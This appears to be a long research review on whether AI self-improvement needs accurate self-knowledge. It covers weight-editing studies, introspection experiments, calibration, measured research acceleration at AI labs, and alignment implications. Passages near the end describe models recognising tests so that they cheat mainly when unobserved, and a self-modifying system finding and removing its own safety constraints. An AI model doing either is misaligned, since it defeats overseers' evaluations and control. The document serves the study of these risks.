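The large gains on small models could mean that the editors had made them better at mathematics, or just that the models had stopped repeating themselves. Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary gradient training of a very small number of weights. The training data were correct answers the 0.8B model had given without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Syed trained the weights with the largest gradients and, as a control, randomly chosen weights.

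| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 accuracy, up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 15.4% |
| Unedited, thinking off | 41.0% |
| 140 weights with the largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 weights with the largest gradients | 42.9% |
| 1,398 weights in random positions | 16.3% |
| 139,750 weights with the largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 139,750 weights in random positions | 43.4% |
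| Astra's edit | 18.9% |

Turning off the thinking mode helped nearly as much as the best edits. Syed concludes that the gradient edits make the thinking mode usable but "add little reasoning ability". They hardly changed the model's scores when thinking was off. The unedited model was also likely to stop when an answer was complete. At the points where the edited model stopped reasoning, the unedited one usually gave stopping a probability of more than 50%, but it rarely reached such a point.

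Astra's edit needs more tokens than the gradient edits. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it reached 52.1% accuracy in Syed's tests, while the two gradient edits reached about 46%. The model with Astra's edit often reasoned for more than 20,000 tokens and was usually right if it finished. The gradient versions finished much sooner but made more mistakes. Adding a half-strength gradient edit to Astra's raised accuracy to 62.2%. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may improve the reasoning, while the gradient edit makes the model stop once it is done.

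A few minutes of gradient descent, which involves no understanding of what it changes, produced most of the benefit and did better at every limit up to 16,384 tokens. Randomly placed edits also worked when they were about as large as Astra's. So stopping loops, at least, required neither a self-model nor an outsider's understanding of the network.

An outside system can also give a model a skill it lacks. In Rivadeneira Quintero's *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote new components into two small language models, without gradient training on the tasks. One set of components multiplies whole numbers. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but the multiplication was correct on every test problem with 13 to 20 digits. Standard fine-tuning with the same budget solved at most 2.1% of these longer problems. Components for six reasoning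 tasks together raised a 1.5B model's score on a wider benchmark from 19.95 to 41.05, while a 7B model from the same family scored roughly 35.

These components act only on their own tasks and did not change the scores on 18 other tasks in the benchmark. For multiplication, the agent also had a manual describing a working design, but for two of the reasoning tasks it designed the computation without one. The agent needed to know how to do each task and how the network represents text, but it did not need to know anything about its own weights or abilities.

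Editing a model's weights can raise its score without giving it a new skill. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an agent edited a small mathematics model to raise its score on differential equations, which measured how closely an answer's text matched a reference solution. The score rose because the edited model copied the references' notation, but the share of correct solutions stayed the same. On a second task, recognising emotions in short texts, the edits made the model more accurate. However, once the agent had chosen which weights to change, a standard statistical method did about as well as the agent's edits.

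### Swapping the editor

Fan and colleagues show that a model can improve its own weights, and the other studies show that outsiders can improve a network too. These studies don't show whether a model has an advantage in editing its own network, because none compares it with an equally able outsider editing the same network. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the editor is always the edited model or its undamaged original, and in the other studies it is always a different model.

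von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, come nearest. They gave ten editor configurations the same tools and the same target, a 4B model called Gemma 3. The tasks included making the word "saffron" mean "cube". The score combined the success of the edit with how well the target kept its other abilities. It ranged from 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.01 for the open model GLM 5.3. Differences in skill are therefore large enough to hide a small advantage from self-knowledge, or to look like one. Gemma 3 was never one of the editors.

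A better design would use two models, A and B, and have each edit both. Suppose that the average gains, in percentage points, are as follows:

| | Editing A | Editing B |
|---|---|---|
| A as editor | 6 | 4 |
| B as editor | 5 | 3 |

A improves itself more than B improves A, which might look like an advantage for the insider. But A is also better at editing B, so it is just the better editor. The insider's advantage is half the difference between the two self-edits and the two cross-edits:

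½ [(6 + 3) − (4 + 5)] = 0

If each model gained two extra points from editing itself, the self-edits would be 8 and 5, and the formula would give 2. The formula removes differences in general editing skill and in how easy each model is to improve. The two models should still be similar in ability, because a strong editor may be better at only some kinds of repair.

This would take many sessions because results vary widely. If the five withdrawals count as zero, the gains in Fan and colleagues' eight sessions have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If other pairings varied as much, measuring the advantage with a standard error of half a point would take about 25 sessions per pairing, or 100 in total. That is feasible because each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor.

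Researchers could also hide whose weights the editor is working on. Fan and colleagues told each model that the weights were its own, whereas *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) hides the network's origin in its benchmark for editors of image-recognition models. If an insider did better only when told the weights were its own, the label might have affected its effort or its choice of edits. An advantage that remained without the label could come from privileged access, or from the editor having learned more about networks of its own family during training. Adding a third target from the same family, with different weights, would help separate these two explanations.

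## Measurements: how well language models know themselves

Researchers have several times compared how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour, which is easier than comparing how well they edit its weights. If the model predicts better than an outsider with the same information, it has privileged access, at least to that behaviour.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine evaluations, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One evaluation measured, for each subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with its actual behaviour. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

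| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
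| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The outside analyst made better use of the model's record than the model did. Other models' predictions about themselves also matched the model's behavior better than its own predictions did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave in general, but little knowledge of how they themselves differ from it. Frontier models were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones. The one effect of the first-person wording was that, when a high rate would be harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the one they gave for AI agents in general.

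These models had no training in self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that a model did this clearly better than a different model trained on the same behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own short answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then reversed the roles. The table shows accuracy on datasets left out of the training.

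| | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama as predictor | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o as predictor | 31.8% | 49.4% |

These figures give the insider an advantage of about 15 percentage points under the formula for comparing two editors. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might internally simulate the start of its reply and use that to predict the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves when Llama was tested on whether a hint or a follow-up would sway its answer. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, predicting Llama's behavior, did so 76.5% of the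 time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no evidence that 21 open models had special access to their own knowledge of language. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences or words, which researchers can read directly, and with the probabilities other models assigned, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers with which training began. Answers and probabilities agreed more when the two models were similar, but being the same model added no further agreement.

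The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and before that training the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Song and colleagues did not train theirs, so they would have missed an ability that appears only after training. They also compared models that were much more similar to each other. Llama and GPT-4o, which Binder and colleagues used, come from different companies, and each may learn to predict a model like itself more easily. Having each model predict the other does not remove this effect. The comparison between similar models is more relevant to a research loop, because a laboratory can usually run an earlier checkpoint of the model it is improving.

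Later results are also mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe a network's internal features described their own features better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. It also reports that the more another model resembled the target, the better it described the target's features.

 

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. Training on thousands of such cases improved the models' predictions about new ones. But in a comparison on two small models, a different model with the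 same training predicted a model's behaviour as well as that model did itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access to their own workings on certain tasks, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

### Reporting behaviour learned in training

A model might also know about a habit because training left it with a description of that habit. Song and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then described their own code as insecure. The models may have already read text that linked insecure code with such descriptions. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), they trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated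 amounts, and the models reported those amounts accurately. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own processing.

A model's stored facts about itself can go out of date, which is a problem if the model keeps changing. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so each new model was partly describing its predecessor. In a research loop, each successor's behaviour would have to be measured again.

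### Noticing a planted concept

To test introspective access, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model when they ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, achieved this by planting a known concept in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it answers.
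2. Subtract the average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents "dust".
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts, add the pattern to its activations, and ask whether it detects one.

A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the thought correctly. Requiring the report first prevented the model from working out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and position in the network. The released models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it agreeable.

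The method has since worked on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied an injection, although its middle layers carried clear signs of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information.

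What the models detect is less clear. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced the original result, often classified these prompts as injections too. When offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the successes.

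*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models notice an anomaly without being able to identify the planted concept. The Qwen results count against the strongest version of this claim, that models can't identify the concept at all. With nine possible concepts, the model's guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about the planted one, out of a maximum of about 3.2. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also interprets its results as evidence that models process information about their internal states before reporting on them. Detecting an anomaly could help a self-improving system recognize that something was wrong. But if the system can't distinguish a strange prompt from a damaged network, it would still need outside tests to find the fault.

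A model can also fail to report a state that affects it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting "pain states" in models. These states changed the models' behaviour, and researchers could still detect them at the point where the answer formed. Models could learn to name the states without error, but without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

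One explanation is that models can report only a small part of what they compute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that part with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much an internal state raises the chance that the model will produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Only a few words score highly at any moment. Most of the model's internal features lie outside the part the lens identifies, which the researchers call the "J-space". When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

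If this is right, a model cannot report most of its processing, whatever question it is asked. An engineer with the lens can read the reportable part from outside, including thoughts that never appear in the output, such as recognizing a bug in code. Zhang and colleagues formally define introspection as requiring a system to simulate its own operations, and they call the abilities of current models "quasi-introspection".

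### Predicting success

It is easier to test how well a model knows its own capabilities, because researchers can ask it how likely it is to succeed and then let it try. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on open problems in mathematics. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were unclear, flawed or already solved, and the model worked on the other 87 over the next three weeks.

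| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved nine. Its calibration, meaning the match between its stated probabilities and its success rate, was very poor. It often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a complete proof. However, its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, was better than chance. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

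Poor calibration is easier to correct from outside than poor discrimination. Anyone with a record of the results could divide all the forecasts by six, which would bring their average down to the actual success rate. The conjectures would stay in the same order, so discrimination would not improve.

Overconfidence is common in more routine work too. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts with their results on tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. Finishing a task does not necessarily help a model judge whether it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had completed its work estimated a 77% chance of success when the true rate was 22%.

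Not every model overrates itself. In preliminary tests in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores by about 20 points, but the newer Claude Opus 5 underrated its own. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 answered 74.5% and 76.0% of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) correctly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.1 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6. One human tester had a gap of 5.3 points.

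*AgentTime* mainly tests whether agents know how long their own work takes, which a system must know to plan experiments within a budget. When asked to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, removing clock times and similar clues made the typical error 2.5 times as large for Astra and 1.9 times as large for Fable. The agents relied heavily on outside clues, so a clock can supply much of this self-knowledge.

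### Recognising tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Binder and colleagues found that models trained in self-prediction improved on a task in this dataset that involves predicting their own output, but showed no consistent gain on the other tasks. A model's ability to predict its own answers thus seems to be separate from its knowledge of its situation.

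For a research loop, the most important part of situational awareness is recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often do this, and provides a way to measure how easy each benchmark is to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines activations instead of answers. In all six models, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. An outside evaluator once declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

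*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. One study it covers found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Recognition that a model does not state may affect its behaviour more. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during some safety tests, and removing these representations could reveal hidden malicious behaviour.

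Suppose that a model cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks but on only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of cheating is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Now suppose that its successor has the same habits but recognises 95% of tests. The measured rate falls to 1.45%, and the loop keeps the successor as an improvement, although it still cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks. Over many rounds, such a loop could select for recognising tests rather than for honesty. The model could therefore influence the result without being able to change the evaluator.

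Test recognition is a smaller problem when the test measures ability. Recognising a test does not enable a model to multiply matrices faster or prove a theorem it otherwise couldn't, though it could help the model do worse on purpose or find a flaw in the scoring. Research loops that measure speed or check proofs are therefore less affected than loops that measure how a successor will behave once people are using it.

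### Whether self-knowledge goes with better research

No study appears to have measured both self-knowledge and research performance across a range of models and tested whether the two are correlated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of models' ability to monitor and regulate their own thinking, suggests that this ability may offer a natural path to self-improvement, but it does not measure whether this happens in research loops.

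The conjecture study is the most relevant because it measured self-assessment on real research problems. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of solving. A random selection of 17 would have included 1.8 solved conjectures on average. A laboratory with limited computing power could therefore have more than doubled the number it expected to solve by following the model's ranking, though this estimate is rough because the model solved only nine conjectures in total.

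The ranking may reflect knowledge of mathematics more than knowledge of the model. Khaitan and colleagues did not ask a second model to rank the same conjectures, and another model might have picked out the easy ones just as well. *Strangers to Themselves* gives some reason to expect this. In its evaluation of ability, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. A model's performance had a correlation of 0.83 with other models' results and 0.43 with its own predictions.

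More capable models are not reliably better at predicting what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. More capable Claude models were better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

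A second experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how self-knowledge could affect decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. After seeing some of its failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began turning down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profits stayed near zero.

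Sonnet's discrimination did not improve. It earned more mainly because it had become more cautious, and it learned that caution from recorded results, not introspection. Deleting or falsifying an agent's records, as suggested for the hyperagents, could show whether an agent also relies on recorded results rather than introspection when it chooses research experiments on a fixed budget. This test would also avoid a problem with comparing different models, which is that general ability could improve both self-knowledge and research.

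## Evidence from laboratories that use AI to build AI

AI companies are already informally testing how far research can go using models that lack accurate self-knowledge. These models often misjudge their own abilities, yet they write much of the code used to build the next models. If this has sped up progress, the speedup did not require accurate self-knowledge. But people still direct the work, so it also matters which parts they still do themselves.

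### How much of the work AI does

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This is a share of the code, so it doesn't show who decided what to write. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measured quantity rather than quality.

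*递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that at Google, AI writes over 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed code changes) involve little human interaction. People can therefore stay involved in most changes even when AI writes most of the code.

According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it now aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers GPT-6 Astra to be that intern. His view is an expert's judgement of the model, not a measurement of how much research it does.

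The score comes from an internal index of self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol reached 57.9% and GPT-5.5 reached 41.7%. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) says the index covers tasks such as repairing research systems, speeding up kernels, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full task list, the weights of the tasks or the formula that combines them, so the score is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close OpenAI is to full automation.

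AISI's primer adds that AI systems in some projects now propose and test their own ideas. People still provide judgement, and Anthropic has tested Claude on part of this by comparing its choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

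### How much faster progress has become

The most direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

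METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

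METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without the added help from AI.

A doubling is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code. One reason may be that other work has not sped up as much. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

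1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code took half the time of a research project and became 8 times as fast. The whole project would be only 1.78 times as fast, and even instant coding could not make it more than twice as fast. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why people can still limit the pace of research after AI takes over most of the coding.

METR's estimate implies only that whatever self-knowledge Claude had was enough for it to contribute to a large speed-up at a company where people set priorities and judged results. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The assessment doesn't establish whether poor self-knowledge, poor research judgement or something else held AI back. Outsiders can't examine this because Anthropic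 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

This kind of evidence also cannot show that the research loop would keep running without people. To find out, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to Claude alone or to Claude under human direction, and compare the results after several months. The comparison would have to last long enough for bad choices of direction to affect the results.

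### TasteVal: choosing and interpreting experiments

Experiments can test parts of research judgement separately. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design a series of experiments and learn from the results. Its eight research tasks include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment, and a separate agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the model can't gain an advantage by being a better programmer.

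Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt. The measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score divided by the time the model took to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts, and most of the difference was the experts' pay.

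The tasks gave quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. In four of them, the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation data. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Opus 5.0 built its own tests, often from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from part of its own training data, and these often predicted the real scores poorly. The models' success here depended on how well they could guess what mattered to someone else, rather than on self-knowledge.

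The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

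Opus 5.5 could still beat the experts overall, so a researcher can be efficient without being good at every part of the job. Novel ideas were not necessary either. None of the models' 540 official submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about whether the models or the experts would do better when a project needs a new idea.

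*rTaste* (2026) tested an earlier stage of research, in which models read a recent paper and propose small experiments. The models differed more in the kind of experiments they proposed than in how often those experiments were sound. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol more often went beyond the paper and set stricter tests, which passed less often. *rTaste* cautions that proposing such experiments is a different ability from proposing new research. It suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals, which would also show whether the agent can identify the ones worth funding.

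### Poor self-assessment or poor taste

A research agent can go wrong because it misjudges its own work, or because it lacks knowledge or taste. In tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, older models such as o1 often improved little on their first solution and mostly adjusted its settings. Newer models kept improving their solutions for longer. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after 30 hours of computation, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

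An agent might also miss the key findings in its results, or prefer its own output to better work by someone else. Only some of these possible failures, and of the others in TasteVal, would be failures of self-assessment:

| Failure | Likely cause | Remedy that needs no self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Limited knowledge or taste | Ask other models or people for proposals |
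| Missing the key findings | Limited taste | Have someone else choose what to report |
| Rarely repeating experiments | Poor research practice | Require repeats before accepting a gain |
| Relying on first attempts | Overconfidence, or a lack of better ideas | Require several attempts and test them all |
| Preferring its own output | Poor self-assessment, or poor taste in general | Use a judge that wrote neither version |

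Even the last failure might have little to do with self-modelling. A model might rate its own report too highly because it can identify the report as its own, or because the report has qualities that the model would overrate in anyone's work. To tell which, researchers could have the model grade its own reports and others of equal quality, without naming the writers. If it gave its own reports two points too many out of ten and the others one and a half, most of the error would be poor judgement of reports in general, and only half a point would be bias towards its own. That half point could still come from favouring familiar wording, so the researchers would also need to vary whether the model is told who wrote each report.

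Relying on first attempts is similarly ambiguous. A model might stop at a weak draft because it misjudges itself and thinks the draft is excellent, or because it knows the draft is weak but cannot think of anything better. More accurate self-assessment would help it continue in the first case, but in the second it would need better ideas.

Some improvements in research practice can also give a model knowledge about itself. In one TasteVal experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed conditions for abandoning a run. Comparing these predictions with the results would show the model, or anyone else, how far to trust its forecasts. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as with the usual setup, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no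 improvement.

### How well human researchers know themselves

People developed AI to this point without accurate insight into their own thinking. The classic evidence for this lack of insight is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

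Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment on problem-solving, which is closer to research. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, the experimenter casually brushed against a cord and set it moving, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Even after persistent questioning, less than a third reported that the hint had helped, so most did not know where their idea had come from.

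Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories of what would plausibly cause it, and that outside observers give much the same explanations. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern in language models, which seem to predict their own behaviour from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know some private facts, such as what they are paying attention to. Their evidence concerns the causes of behaviour, so it does not show how well researchers know their own abilities.

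Later evidence shows that skilled people can misjudge their own performance too. In a 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Timing the tasks showed that the work took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

AI tools have since improved, so the slowdown itself is out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that ten of the original developers needed 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones needed 4% less. Neither result clearly excluded a slowdown. METR considered both estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers refused to take part without AI or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

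Researchers inside AI laboratories may make the same kind of error. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers were asked in February 2026 how much Claude Opus 4.6 increased their productivity, and their median estimate was twofold. Their average estimate for Mythos Preview was fourfold. Todd doubts the size of these gains because of METR's earlier study. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

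Anthropic's managers were also unsure how much the company's research was accelerating. In August 2026, the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

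The record of human researchers is strong evidence that AI research does not require accurate introspection. It is weaker evidence that researchers need no self-knowledge at all, because people usually have some idea of what they are good at. Researchers can also be wrong about where an idea came from and still find out whether it works, because colleagues criticise their plans, experiments contradict their hunches and other groups try to repeat their results.

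Human blind spots also change little from one generation to the next, so scientists have had time to develop checks for them, such as control groups and blind grading. An automated research loop may replace its main model every few months. A check that catches one model's typical errors might miss those of its successor, so the checks would have to change along with the models.

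## What each answer would mean for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This problem recurs in every round of a research loop, because each successor may end up with different goals from its parent. Whether the loop needs self-knowledge affects what warning signs developers would have and what their safety measures would depend on.

### If self-improvement requires accurate self-knowledge

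If automated AI research could not sustain itself until the systems doing it modeled themselves accurately, accurate self-modeling would be a warning sign. Developers could, for example, test how well each new model predicts the effects of changes to its own weights, and tighten their safeguards as the scores rose.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, write that if no system can cross it, AI will go on depending on outside feedback, which keeps people involved. A system that can cross it could find the safety constraints in its own code and remove them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend regular outside audits and a human veto over self-modification, enforced by equipment that the system cannot reach physically or administratively.

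The value of this alarm depends on whether introspection is strictly necessary. If it is, an accurate measure of introspection would never miss a runaway loop, although it might give false alarms about systems that later stall. If introspection only helps, a loop could run away while the scores stayed low.

A low score could also understate what a system knows about itself. Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves well only after training, and a Qwen model detected planted concepts far more often after reading one document. Developers would have to try hard to bring out a model's introspection before concluding that it had little. They would also have to test the whole research loop, because its records and other models can contain knowledge that the main model lacks.

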